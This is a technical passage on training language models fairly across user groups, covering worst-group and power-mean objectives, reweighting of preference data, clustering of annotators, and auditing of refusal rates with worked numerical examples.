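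None of the language-model experiments above held measured harm below a limit while helping the worst-off group. The two-group example shows what could happen. Group B writes 5% of the prompts, and the cost model wrongly scores answers to those prompts at 1.0 instead of 0.2. When the average cost is limited to 0.175, a model trained the ordinary way answers 92% of group A's prompts and 2% of group B's.

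Now let training maximise the answer rate of the worse-off group under the same limit. At the solution both groups have the same rate p, and the average cost is

0.95 × 0.2p + 0.05 × 1.0p = 0.24p

Setting this equal to 0.175 gives p = 73%. The share of B's prompts that the model answers rises by 71 percentage points, while the share of all prompts answered falls from 87% to 73%. In the game, B ends with a weight of 21%, about four times its share of the prompts. For every 1,000 prompts, B gains about 36 answers and A loses about 178.

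Group B gains a great deal, so this is not levelling down. But it is an inefficient way to deal with a scoring error, since with correct scores the model could answer 87.5% of the prompts from both groups.

The price also depends on B's size and on the limit:

| B's share of prompts | Limit | A, ordinary objective | B, ordinary objective | All, ordinary objective | Both groups, worst-group objective |
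|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.175 | 92% | 2% | 87% | 73% |
| 50% | 0.175 | 95% | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 5% | 0.2 | 96% | 37% | 93% | 83% |
| 1% | 0.2 | 97% | 80% | 97% | 96% |

At a given limit, A loses the fewest points under this objective when B is very small. If B writes 1% of the prompts, it gains 16 points and A loses about one. Raising B's share to half increases A's loss to 66 points, while B gains 13.

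### Between the average and the worst group

A developer who finds the full worst-group objective too costly can mix it with the average. Ramesh and colleagues propose

(1 − χ) · Σ μ_g · L_g + χ · max over g of L_g

Here μ_g is a fixed weight for each group, and χ sets the mix between the average and the worst group, from 0 (only the average counts) to 1 (only the worst group counts). Each group gets a weight of at least (1 − χ)μ_g, so no group gets all the weight unless χ is 1. Ramesh and colleagues leave the choice of χ open.

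The choice of χ can be delicate. In the two-group example with the limit of 0.175, using the mix with μ_g equal to each group's share of the prompts, the model answers 86% of A's prompts and 22% of B's at χ = 0.05. At χ = 0.10 it answers 80% of A's and 48% of B's. For any χ above one sixth, it answers 73% of each group's prompts. A developer who tried only 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 would get the same result each time and might conclude that χ had no effect.

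Generalized means offer a smoother range. If u_g is how well group g does and s_g is its share of the prompts, the objective is

(Σ s_g · u_g^p)^(1/p)

The power mean of the groups' scores is the ordinary average when its exponent p is 1. As p falls, low scores count for more. The power mean approaches the geometric mean, which economists call Nash welfare, as p approaches 0, and only the worst group matters as p approaches −∞. *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) uses power means to combine several objectives or the wishes of several groups. Its method breaks the problem into a series of weighted averages. If a developer already has a model for each objective, it can combine their outputs with almost no further training.

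The next table applies generalized means to only the answer rates in the two-group example. It leaves out the KL penalty, so B's answer rate is zero in the first row.

| Objective | A's prompts answered | B's prompts answered | All prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average (p = 1) | 92% | 0% | 87.5% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 87.5% | 17.5% | 84% |
| p = −1 | 82% | 37% | 80% |
| p = −4 | 77% | 56% | 76% |
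| Worst group (p = −∞) | 73% | 73% | 73% |

The geometric mean gives the same result as a separate limit of 0.175 for each group. It divides the cost budget in proportion to the number of prompts, so each group's average cost equals the overall limit. Developers should use it with answer rates or win rates rather than raw reward scores, because the formula requires positive numbers and adding a constant to the scores would change which model ranks highest.

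Stricter fairness (a lower p) can also slow learning. *Price of Fairness in Bandits* (Sarkar, Dutta and Chowdhury, 2026) studies a learner that repeatedly chooses among k options, such as treatments, and is meant to be fair to the person in each round. For p between 0 and −1, the proved lower bound on the learner's shortfall after T rounds scales as √(k/T), the same rate as for the ordinary average. Below −1 it scales as √(k^|p|/T). With 16 options and p = −2, the bound takes 16 times as many rounds to fall to a given level as it does for the ordinary average, ignoring constants. These results concern fairness between rounds, so they only suggest that very strict objectives would need more data in language-model training.

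Other researchers accept only changes that leave no group worse off. Economists call such a change a Pareto improvement if at least one group gains. Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, pursue this in reward models. They first train a specialist model for each group, then train a single model to reproduce the right specialist's score differences on each group's comparisons. That model reads a user's identity and past choices but needs no group label when in use. The table gives its accuracy on two datasets:

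| Dataset | Group | Ordinary training | Reweighting | PAFO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal-LLM | Minority | 56.7% | 73.3% | 75.0% |
| Personal-LLM | Majority | 87.9% | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| DSP | Minority | 31.5% | 72.7% | 74.5% |
| DSP | Majority | 78.8% | 76.4% | 78.7% |

Both groups gained on Personal-LLM. On DSP, the minority's accuracy rose 43 points while the majority's stayed almost the same, whereas reweighting lowered the majority's accuracy by 2.4 points. Giving the model information about the user probably explains much of this, because one model can then score responses differently for people who disagree. The experiments test only the reward model, so they do not show how a language model trained on its scores would treat the two groups.

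Zhao and colleagues use the term "Pareto fairness" for a state in which no group can gain unless another loses. That state can still be very unequal. In the two-group example, a model that answers 92% of A's prompts and 2% of B's satisfies the definition, because it has reached the limit and could answer more of B's prompts only by answering fewer of A's.

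## Reweighting and resampling the training data

A worst-group objective changes each group's influence as training goes on. A simpler approach is to fix that influence before training starts. Reweighting gives each example i a weight wᵢ, so that training minimises

Σ wᵢ · lossᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Resampling draws some examples more often than others, which on average has the same effect as reweighting them. The most common choice is inverse-size weighting, which gives each example from group g a weight proportional to 1/N_g, where N_g is the number of examples in the group. Every group then has the same total weight. With 9,500 examples from a majority and 500 from a minority, each minority example counts 19 times as much as each majority example.

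### Where weights can enter

A developer can reweight the comparisons that train the reward model, the labelled responses that train the cost model, or the prompts used in reinforcement learning, and these choices have different effects.

Weighting the reward model's training comparisons changes how much each group's preferences count. In the earlier example of a majority and a minority who disagree about responses A and B, the pooled model predicted that A would win 73% of comparisons. If both groups have equal total weight, the model predicts 45%, the midpoint between their rates of 80% and 10%. With a β of 0.25, the ideal language model then writes A 31% of the time instead of 98%. Weighting the comparisons in DPO shifts the balance in the same way.

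Giving a small group's examples more weight can reduce the cost model's errors when those errors come from a shortage of examples. Kim and colleagues reduced such errors in an image-prompt filter by using equal shares of each dialect in the training data. But if annotators labelled a group's harmless responses as harmful, extra weight on those labels would reinforce the mistake.

Reweighting the prompts doesn't change their reward and cost scores, but it can change the model's behaviour through λ and through the parameters that all prompts share. Suppose again that the model cannot distinguish a group's harmless prompts from similarly worded harmful ones, and that with λ at 2, the net score for answering is 0.6 on a harmless prompt and −5 on a harmful one. If 80% of these prompts are harmless, the average score is −0.52 and the model answers 11% of them. Giving the harmless prompts five times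 the weight raises their weighted share to 95% and the answer rate to 78%, for harmful and harmless prompts alike.

### The price in variance

When a few examples carry much of the weight, the result depends heavily on which examples the developer happened to collect. The effective sample size, which *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) reports for a weighted set of test results, estimates how many equally weighted examples would give the same precision:

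n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

For the 9,500 majority and 500 minority examples, the effective sample size depends on the minority's share of the total weight:

| Minority's share of the weight | Weight of a minority example relative to a majority one | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (no reweighting) | 1 | 10,000 |
| 10% | 2.1 | 9,500 |
| 20% | 4.8 | 6,790 |
| 30% | 8.1 | 4,320 |
| 50% (inverse-size weights) | 19 | 1,900 |

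Doubling the minority's share reduces the effective sample size by only 5%, but giving both groups equal shares reduces it by 81%. These figures describe the precision of an average over both groups. The minority's own average still depends on the same 500 examples, whatever their weight.

The formula is only a rule of thumb. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) show in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* that the formula's derivation depends on so many approximations that it can give a poor estimate even in the simulation methods for which statisticians use it. Applying it to a neural network is even less rigorous.

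Inverse-size weights are often too strong for the amount of data available, as Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024) argue in *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts*. They analyse a linear regression in which two groups have different average outcomes and the model cannot see who belongs to which group. Weights that match the target population remove the bias towards the larger group but increase the variance. The best share of weight for the smaller group is approximately

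p* = (p_target + η · p_data) / (1 + η), with η = σ²(d + 1) / [n · D² · p_data(1 − p_data)]

Here p_data is the group's share of the data and p_target is its share of the population that the model should serve. The data contain n examples with d features each, σ² is the noise variance, and D is the difference between the groups' average outcomes. Suppose the group supplies 5% of the data, the target is 50%, σ² and D are both 1, and there are 99 features. The best share is about 19% with 1,000 examples, 42% with 10,000 and 49% with 100,000.

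No formula gives the best weights for a large network, so Holstege and colleagues choose the weights that perform best on held-out data. When they retrained the last layer of image and text classifiers with these weights, average and worst-group accuracy generally improved over standard weights. The gains were larger when the dataset or the minority group was small.

### Reweighting the two-group example

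The table compares several ways of helping group B in the two-group example, where the cost model scores harmless answers to B too high. The last column gives the average measured cost on real traffic, where B writes 5% of the prompts. The limit on this average is 0.175.

| Change | λ | A's prompts answered | B's prompts answered | All prompts answered | Measured cost on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
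| None | 2.01 | 92% | 2% | 87% | 0.175 |
| Equal shares of training prompts | 1.41 | 95% | 16% | 91% | 0.188 |
| Equal shares, with costs weighted back to real traffic | 2.17 | 67% | 96% | 68% | 0.175 |
| B's reward doubled | 2.46 | 88% | 14% | 85% | 0.175 |
| B's cost score corrected | 2.57 | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 0.175 |

Resampling the prompts so that A and B have equal shares changes only λ. During training, A's average cost of 0.189 and B's of 0.16 count equally, so the overall average meets the limit. Real traffic comes mostly from A, so the model exceeds the limit on real traffic. The developer could tighten the training limit to about 0.10 to bring the cost on real traffic back to 0.175, but λ would then return to 2.01 and B's answer rate to 2%.

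The developer could instead keep the equal shares and multiply each cost by the group's real share divided by its training share. This factor is 1.9 for A and 0.1 for B. The limit then applies to real traffic, but the penalty on each unit of measured cost becomes 4.1 for A and 0.22 for B. The model then answers almost all of B's prompts and only two-thirds of A's. If some of B's prompts were actually dangerous, the low penalty would also weaken B's protection.

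Doubling B's reward raises an answer's reward to 2, which is still less than its penalty of 2.46, and B gains about 12 percentage points. When the cost score is corrected instead, B gains about 86 points, and A loses only about one point more than it does with doubling. Reweighting is therefore a poor substitute for a correct score when the developer can obtain one.

### Weighting preference data

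Inverse-size weights correct only for differences in group size, so they did not help in Ramesh and colleagues' synthetic tests when the groups were equally large but one was harder to learn. A group can be hard to learn because the responses it compares are almost equally good, so its choices reveal little about its preferences. When the groups differed in both size and difficulty, inverse-size weights left the worst-off group with a clearly higher loss than GR-DPO did.

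Weights can also make the pool of annotators more representative of the population. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) uses a lottery to select panels of annotators that match the demographics of US adults. One version of the method trains a model on the comparisons from a single panel of 145 people. Another uses all 1,394 annotators and weights each by their chance of selection.

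An 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained with each version. GPT-5.2 ranked the models' answers to 3,000 questions, using 75 principles that about 1,000 US adults had proposed and voted on. The weighted version beat the model trained normally on all the comparisons 52.0% of the time, and the single-panel version beat it 61.8% of the time. The panel had supplied only 5,737 of the 57,750 comparisons.

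Better representation alone cannot explain the panel's advantage. Sana and colleagues prove that the weighted objective equals the average of the objectives for all panels the lottery could select. They drew only one panel for training, so part of its advantage may be luck. The gain from weighting is also hard to attribute to demographics because, unlike ordinary training, the weighted version stopped annotators who supplied many comparisons from counting more than others.

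A developer can also learn the weights from a small set of trusted comparisons. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, do this for reward models in three repeated steps:

1. Train the reward model, or part of the way, with the current weights.
2. Calculate how a small change in each example's weight would affect the loss on the trusted set.
3. Raise the weights that would lower this loss and reduce those that would increase it.

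The training data were 155,577 comparisons from Arena, where members of the public compare chatbots' answers. The trusted set had 6,796 comparisons in science, mathematics and coding. On separate test comparisons from these fields, weighting reduced the loss from 0.663 to 0.557. This means the typical probability (geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct choice rose from about 52% to 57%. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693, so the unweighted model was only slightly better than chance.

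The group here is a set of topics. The same method could use comparisons from speakers of a dialect as the trusted set, but this is untested. The weights would serve only those speakers, so the developer would need to check what other groups lost.

Disagreement with the majority is a less reliable basis for weights. Oh and colleagues calculated their lower weights for comparisons that contradicted a general-purpose reward model as follows:

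weight = min{exp[(r⁺ − r⁻)/β], 1}

r⁺ and r⁻ are that model's scores for the responses that participants preferred and rejected, and β here controls how sharply the weight falls. If β is 1, a one-point disagreement reduces the weight to 0.37 and a three-point disagreement reduces it to 0.05. They also tried the opposite, giving more weight to these comparisons. Average accuracy fell from 62.1% to 56.6%, although accuracy on the comparisons that set each country apart rose from 27.4% to 46.7%.

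The best results came from removing most comparisons on which the general-purpose model already agreed and giving less weight to the strongest disagreements. This raised average accuracy to 63.4% after tuning. With a larger reward model, the best weighting reached only 63.0%, compared with 62.9% for ordinary training, so the benefit may depend on the model.

Some weighting methods deliberately suppress minority preferences. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Preferences Diverge*, trained image generators with less weight on comparisons that the model predicted wrongly or inconsistently. These comparisons include labelling errors and differences in taste. In one example, 18 of 25 people preferred the same image, but the other seven had not necessarily made a mistake. Developers who use such weighting to remove noise should check whose comparisons lose influence.

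### A simulation in which reweighting harmed the smaller group

Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, tested a widely used weighting scheme on classifiers that predict an event, such as an illness. They ran six conditions, with 3,000 simulated datasets of 10,000 people for each. The scheme gives each person the weight

w = P(group) · P(outcome) / P(group and outcome)

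In one condition, the minority made up 20% of the population, and the event the classifier was meant to detect affected 13.5% of the minority and 10% of everyone else. Reweighting raised the share of the minority's cases that the classifier missed from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 minority members. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points. The gap in missed cases between the groups narrowed, but about three-quarters of the narrowing was levelling down, meaning that it came from the minority's results getting worse.

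The weights explain the result. The event affects 10.7% of the whole population and 13.5% of the minority, so each minority case has a weight of 0.107/0.135 = 0.79, and each minority non-case has a weight of 0.893/0.865 = 1.03. The group's total weight stays the same, unlike under inverse-size weighting. In the reweighted data the event is equally common in both groups, so the classifier learns to predict a lower risk for the minority. The log-odds of the event fall by about 0.26, which lowers a person's predicted risk from 55% to about 48%. With a cut-off of 50%, the classifier no longer flags that person.

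Small groups are affected most because the larger group mostly determines the overall rate. When the higher-risk group was the majority, its log-odds fell by only 0.07 and its missed cases rose by 2.0 points. The same weights cut the minority's missed cases by 11.2 points when its risk was lower than everyone else's.

The simulated labels were accurate. If doctors had instead missed many cases in a group, the group's recorded rate would be too low, and reweighting could partly correct the error. Ionescu and colleagues found the same general pattern with six types of classifier, including a small neural network, but they did not test language models.

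The same problem could arise with a cost model or safety filter that labels text as safe or harmful, because it does a similar job. If a group's training examples contained more harmful text than average, these weights would lower the group's cost scores and could weaken its protection. If they contained less, the weights would raise its scores, and the model could refuse more of the group's harmless prompts. A developer should compare each group's errors before and after reweighting.

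### Whether the weights fade during training

Weighting some training examples more heavily than others can lose its effect as a large network keeps training. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a network to distinguish cats from dogs, giving one kind of image up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many new images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, they had no clear effect. The weights' effect also faded when they fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise sentences with the same meaning.

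Weights matter when a model cannot avoid errors on some examples without making errors on others. A network that can fit every training example has no such trade-off, so the effect of the weights can fade. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) explains this fading mathematically. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) traces it to the shape of common loss functions.

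With the logistic loss, a well-fitted example's influence on the model is roughly w · exp(−m), where w is the example's weight and m is its margin, a measure of how confidently the model gets it right. Multiplying the weight by 19 has the same effect as reducing the margin by ln 19, or about 2.9. That reduction is large relative to a margin of 5 but small relative to a margin of 100, so its relative size shrinks as training continues and margins grow.

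Wang and colleagues instead use a loss that falls more slowly, such as 1/m, where m is the example's margin. An example with weight w then pulls on the model with strength w/m², so one with 19 times the weight has the same pull when its margin is about 4.4 times as large, however long training lasts. In their image tests, this loss gave up to 9% higher accuracy than ordinary reweighting. Reward models and DPO usually use the logistic loss, so the effect of example weights could fade there too.

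Brief fine-tuning usually stops before this happens. Developers typically fine-tuned BERT for three or four passes through the data, but Byrd and Lipton needed more than 100 before the results settled under the most extreme weights. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) notes that weights can still matter when training has a limited number of steps. Driss and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They learned weights with a 0.5-billion-parameter model and reused them for reward models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The weights improved all three after a single pass.

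Because resampling repeats a small group's examples, the model can still train on them long enough for weights to lose their effect. Suppose a developer draws 30,000 times, half from the 9,500 majority examples and half from the 500 minority examples. This is as many draws as three ordinary passes, but each minority example appears about 30 times and each majority example about 1.6 times. The model may memorise the minority's comparisons before it has seen much of the majority's data twice. Sagawa and colleagues found that early stopping or strong regularisation helped group DRO with a similar problem. Byrd and Lipton found that penalising large parameters restored some of the effect of fixed weights, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, did not.

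Discarding some of the majority's examples had a lasting effect in Byrd and Lipton's experiments because it changed which examples the network had to fit. But with 500 minority examples, cutting the majority to the same number would leave only 1,000 examples in total, compared with an effective sample of 1,900 if each example were instead weighted by the inverse of its group's size.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes new responses throughout training and has no fixed set of correct answers to memorise, so these experiments are weaker evidence of how weighting the prompts would affect it.

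### Collecting more data from the group

New examples from a small group add information that weights cannot. With equal total weights, the effective sample size for two groups is

n_eff = 4 · N_A · N_B / (N_A + N_B)

Adding 500 minority examples to the original 500 raises the effective sample size from 1,900 to about 3,620. Adding 500 majority examples instead raises it only to about 1,905, and it can't exceed 2,000 with only 500 minority examples, however much majority data is added. New minority examples can also cover phrasing and topics that the first 500 missed.

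Reweighting costs less than recruiting annotators, and the two work well together. Driss and colleagues tested three ways to use a limited number of specialist comparisons (in science, mathematics and coding) alongside about 33,000 general ones. They trained on all the specialist comparisons, used them all to set the weights, or used 250 to set the weights and trained on the rest. The last option gave the lowest test loss for every number of specialist comparisons they tried, from about 1,700 to 6,796.

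Weighting can also make machine-written labels more useful when human ones are scarce. In another test, Driss and colleagues combined 45,000 human comparisons with 110,000 labelled by Google's Gemini. Without weighting, the human comparisons alone gave the best reward model, but with learned weights the mixture did better than either source alone. If the labelling model makes mistakes on a dialect, the trusted comparisons would need to come from speakers of that dialect, or the weights could favour those mistakes.

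Weighting examples by the inverse of their group's size requires a group label for every training example. Learning the weights only requires the developer to know which trusted comparisons come from the group, so it also works for training data with no record of who wrote or labelled it.

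## Training when group membership is not recorded

Learning weights from trusted comparisons still requires a developer to know which group supplied the comparisons, and often nobody has this information. Many services do not ask users about race, religion or health, both to respect their privacy and because laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restrict the use of such data. Prompts also may not reveal these traits, since a question about a tax form looks the same whoever asks it. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues add in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) that it can be unclear in advance which groups need protection.

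Training only for the groups a developer can list may not help the others. Group DRO minimises the largest loss of any listed group. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) proves that a group omitted from the list may do no better under this method than under ordinary training, or that the method may allow a solution that is worse for that group.

### Sorting annotators by their choices

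MaxMin-RLHF needs a reward model for each annotator group. When nobody has recorded the groups, Chakraborty and colleagues infer them by expectation-maximization, which alternates between guessing who belongs together and refitting the models. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with that many reward models. Each round has two steps:

1. Assign each annotator to the reward model that gives the highest probability to all of that person's choices together.
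2. Refit each reward model on the comparisons from its assigned annotators.

The table works through the first step for three invented annotators with three comparisons each.

| Annotator | Model 1's probabilities for the choices | Product | Model 2's probabilities for the choices | Product | Assigned to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.7, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.336 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.060 | Model 1 |
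| Ben | 0.5, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.090 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.5 | 0.210 | Model 2 |
| Carla | 0.9, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.108 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.125 | Model 2 |

Model 1 predicted two of Carla's choices better than model 2, but it was so wrong about the other one that the developer assigns her to model 2. The developer then refits model 1 on Ana's comparisons and model 2 on Ben's and Carla's. The refitted models give new probabilities, so Carla may move to model 1 in the next round.

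This method sorted all 60 simulated annotators correctly, but the test was easy. The annotators were split evenly between two groups, and the researchers set the number of groups to two.

A small minority is harder to find. In the earlier example, the 90% majority chose response A over response B 80% of the time, and the 10% minority did so 10% of the time. Even with a perfect reward model for each group, one such comparison per person is not enough to separate the groups, because the method assigns everyone who chose B to the minority's model, and two-thirds of those people belong to the majority. With five comparisons per person, the majority still makes up about a third of the people assigned to that model, and with ten, about 5%.

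To find out whether lasting groups exist at all, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, propose asking some annotators to judge the same pair twice. They prove that

disagreement between two annotators − disagreement between one annotator's two answers = τ/2

τ measures how much preferences vary between people, and it is zero when everyone has the same preferences. In the example, two annotators disagree 39.4% of the time, while one annotator asked twice gives different answers 30.6% of the time. If everyone preferred A 73% of the time, both figures would be 39.4%. The result assumes that an annotator's two answers are independent. Annotators who remember their first answer may repeat it, which would exaggerate how much preferences vary between people.

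Collecting two comparisons from the same person can also improve training. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that anonymous comparisons are not enough to determine the average reward across different types of people. In its example, a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. DPO favours medium summaries, although these have the lowest average reward. Shirali and colleagues derive an approximate correction that needs only a second comparison from the same person.

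### Clusters that match no known group

People who label alike may not share a demographic background. In *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization*, Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2026) grouped 348 people into three clusters by how they had labelled English tweets as sexist or not. People in the three clusters labelled an average of 22%, 44% and 64% of tweets as sexist. Cluster membership was not significantly associated with gender, age, ethnicity, education or country.

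The clusters may not reflect stable differences between people. Each team of six annotators labelled its own set of about 57 tweets, so someone's rate of "sexist" labels depends partly on the tweets they received. Mohammadi and colleagues also chose the number of clusters. For the Spanish data, they used three to keep strict and lenient labellers apart, although two scored better on a standard measure of cluster quality.

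They then fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4.1 mini for each cluster. After further training with DPO on only the tweets where clusters disagreed, the models exaggerated their clusters' views. The model for the strictest cluster called 95.3% of tweets sexist, compared with 63.5% for the annotators it represented, and the most lenient model called 1.5% sexist, compared with 21.5% for its annotators. Adding examples on which the clusters agreed prevented this.

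An auditor can check the clusters by asking a sample of annotators to report the relevant traits and comparing their answers with the clusters. The auditor can also cluster the annotators twice, using a different half of each person's comparisons each time. If the two runs group people differently, a worst-group objective based on one run would protect groups that do not appear in the other.

### Finding groups during policy training

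Clustering annotators does not identify which users a language model serves badly. Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, instead group the model's responses while reinforcement learning is under way. They add a small classifier to the critic, the network that predicts how much reward a response will earn. Training then alternates between two goals:

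- The classifier divides the responses so that the groups' average rewards differ as much as possible.
- The language model maximises average reward minus a penalty on the variance between those group averages.

Zheng and colleagues also multiply the KL penalty by the probability that a response belongs to the high-reward group. This lets the model move further from the reference model on prompts where it does badly.

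They tested the method on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The table shows each method's win rate minus its loss rate against ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, as judged by GPT-4. Group DRO used groups inferred by the same method.

| Training | Harmful prompts | Helpfulness prompts | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | +14.5 points | +22.8 points | +16.4 points |
| Full method with a fixed KL penalty | +6.7 points | +15.4 points | +8.4 points |
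| Group DRO | +9.3 points | +7.3 points | +3.1 points |

The full method did best in all three tests. But on harmful prompts it fell behind group DRO when the KL penalty was fixed, so its lead there may come from the looser penalty rather than from equalising the groups. The reported significance test is also weak evidence, because it checked only whether wins, ties and losses were equally common. A large number of ties alone would make the result significant.

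Penalising variance can also encourage levelling down. The results above used a weight of 0.01 on the penalty. With a weight of 1, the model lost more often than it won on harmful prompts and summaries.

These results do not show that any group of users benefited. The classifier separates easy prompts from hard ones, but Zheng and colleagues did not check whether the hard ones came from particular groups of users. An auditor could read a sample of each and record every prompt's language, dialect and topic. If the two samples are similar in these respects, the method is probably responding to something other than group membership.

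### Protecting every group above a chosen size

A developer can also protect groups without identifying them. Sort all the prompts by loss, and let W be the mean loss of the worst 5%. For any group with at least 5% of the prompts,

group's mean loss ≤ mean of the same number of highest losses ≤ W

The first step holds because no set of prompts can have a higher total loss than the same number of highest-loss prompts. The second holds because enlarging the worst 5% adds only prompts with equal or lower losses. Reducing W therefore lowers an upper bound on the mean loss of every such group, including groups nobody has thought of. The bound is weaker for smaller groups. If losses cannot be negative, a group with 1% of the prompts can have a mean loss of up to 5W.

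Hashimoto and colleagues prove a similar bound for a smoother objective, the average of

max{loss − η, 0}²

Training ignores examples with a loss below the threshold η and gives more weight to those further above it. A test of this method used a text autocomplete system trained on tweets in African American and standard American English. Crowd workers used the system to retype tweets written in one of the two dialects. For African American English, median satisfaction rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who would keep using the system rose from 70% to 85%. Both measures fell slightly for standard English. The workers did not have to speak the dialect they typed, so the test only approximates real use.

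Poor service can also shrink a group. In a simulation by Hashimoto and colleagues, dissatisfied users left, so each new model had less data from their group. In most runs with ordinary training, accuracy for one of two initially equal groups fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. With the robust objective, accuracy for that group stayed near 80%.

The bound is always valid, but it can be too loose to be useful. In the two-group example, under the average limit of 0.175, the model refuses 8% of group A's prompts and 98% of group B's. If the loss is each prompt's probability of refusal, B's prompts are exactly the worst 5%, and W is 98%. With correct cost scores, W would be 12.5%. An auditor could detect the problem from W without knowing that B exists.

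This fails if the auditor collects only one response per prompt and counts it as a refusal or an answer. The model refuses about 13% of prompts with or without the scoring error, so the worst 5% are all refusals and W is 100% in both cases.

Sending each prompt several times gives an estimate of its refusal probability, but it introduces another error. Suppose every prompt has a 12.5% chance of refusal and the auditor sends each one ten times. The 5% of prompts with the most refusals would show a refusal rate of about 36% by luck alone. The auditor should use one batch of responses to pick the worst prompts and a fresh batch to measure W.

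### Mislabelled comparisons and correct refusals

High loss does not always mean that a model serves someone badly. Hashimoto and colleagues warn that high-loss examples planted by an adversary can easily resemble a minority, and ordinary mistakes can too. Suppose annotators clicked the wrong response in 3% of comparisons, and the reward model gives the right response a probability of 95%, so each mistake has a loss of 3.0. A minority supplies another 5% of the comparisons, and the model gives the minority's choices a probability of 40%, so each has a loss of 0.92.

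The worst 5% then contains all the mistakes but only two-fifths of the minority's comparisons, so the mistakes get 60% of the weight. With the squared objective and η at 0.5, they get 78%. The reward model would then mostly learn to reproduce wrong clicks.

Correct refusals cause a similar problem. If the loss measures how unhelpful a response is, refusals of dangerous requests will have some of the highest losses. If such requests make up at least 5% of the prompts, refusals could account for the entire worst 5% of losses, and training would push the model to answer the requests. Zheng and colleagues' method has the same risk if correct refusals earn low rewards, because it loosens the KL penalty on low-reward responses. A developer can reduce the risk by applying these objectives only to prompts that people have checked and found harmless.

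To detect either problem, an auditor can read 100 random examples from those with the most weight and sort them into real failures, labelling mistakes and correct refusals. If 60 are labelling mistakes, the true share among the heavily weighted examples is probably between 50% and 70%. The auditor should also test the trained model on harmful prompts. If W falls while the rate of dangerous answers rises, the model may be learning to answer requests it should refuse.

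### Very many overlapping groups

Sometimes a developer has recorded people's traits but doesn't know which combinations of them matter. Eaton and colleagues address this with a game between a regulator and a learner. The regulator finds the group furthest below its minimum reward and increases the value of rewards to that group. The learner then trains the policy on the adjusted rewards, and the process repeats.

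The result is a mixture of the policies from all the rounds. A group's reward can meet the minimum on average even if some policies in the mixture fall well below it. Eaton and colleagues suggest counting only the shortfalls, so that a surplus under one policy cannot offset a shortfall under another. RePO similarly counts only harmful responses.

Eaton and colleagues set a minimum for each group's total reward, not for the reward per member. In their test on a small network with three groups, one group had a single member, and the policy had to visit that member unusually often to meet the minimum. A developer working with users would need to scale each minimum to the group's size. Eaton and colleagues leave reinforcement learning from human feedback to future work.

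In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) study preference data from users in overlapping groups. Their algorithm, GLHF, keeps a separate probability distribution over a fixed set of responses for each group. For each user, it uses a weighted mix of the distributions for the groups they belong to. When a user compares two responses, the algorithm uses the choice to update the distributions for all of that user's groups.

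Brodkey and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons, no single distribution can be much more popular with the members of any listed group than the responses GLHF gives them. The number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups but is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share of users. If 20 independent traits each apply to half of users, one full combination covers about one user in a million. Protecting that group would take roughly a million times as many comparisons as protecting the whole population. Each update can also involve every group that includes the user, so computation may become impractical before the data run out.

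One test of GLHF used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people in six overlapping groups. Each group's result was the satisfaction it could get from its best single distribution over the coffees, divided by the satisfaction it actually got, so lower is better. For the worst-off group, this ratio averaged 1.08 with GLHF and 1.28 with population-wide training, which served everyone the same distribution. Serving the coffees at random gave 1.12, so most of GLHF's advantage came from avoiding harm that population-wide training had caused. In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to one question while playing 16 personas. The ratio was 1.07 with GLHF, 1.36 with population-wide training and 1.74 with random answers. Neither test involved training a language model.

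Both methods need data on users' traits, so neither can protect a group defined by a trait that nobody recorded. GLHF needs this data during use as well as training.

Searching many groups can also produce false alarms. Suppose a model refuses 10% of harmless prompts from each of 1,000 groups, and an auditor tests 40 prompts per group. The worst group will typically show a refusal rate of about 28% by chance. Retesting that group on new prompts would reveal the error, so a developer should do this before changing the training to help the group.
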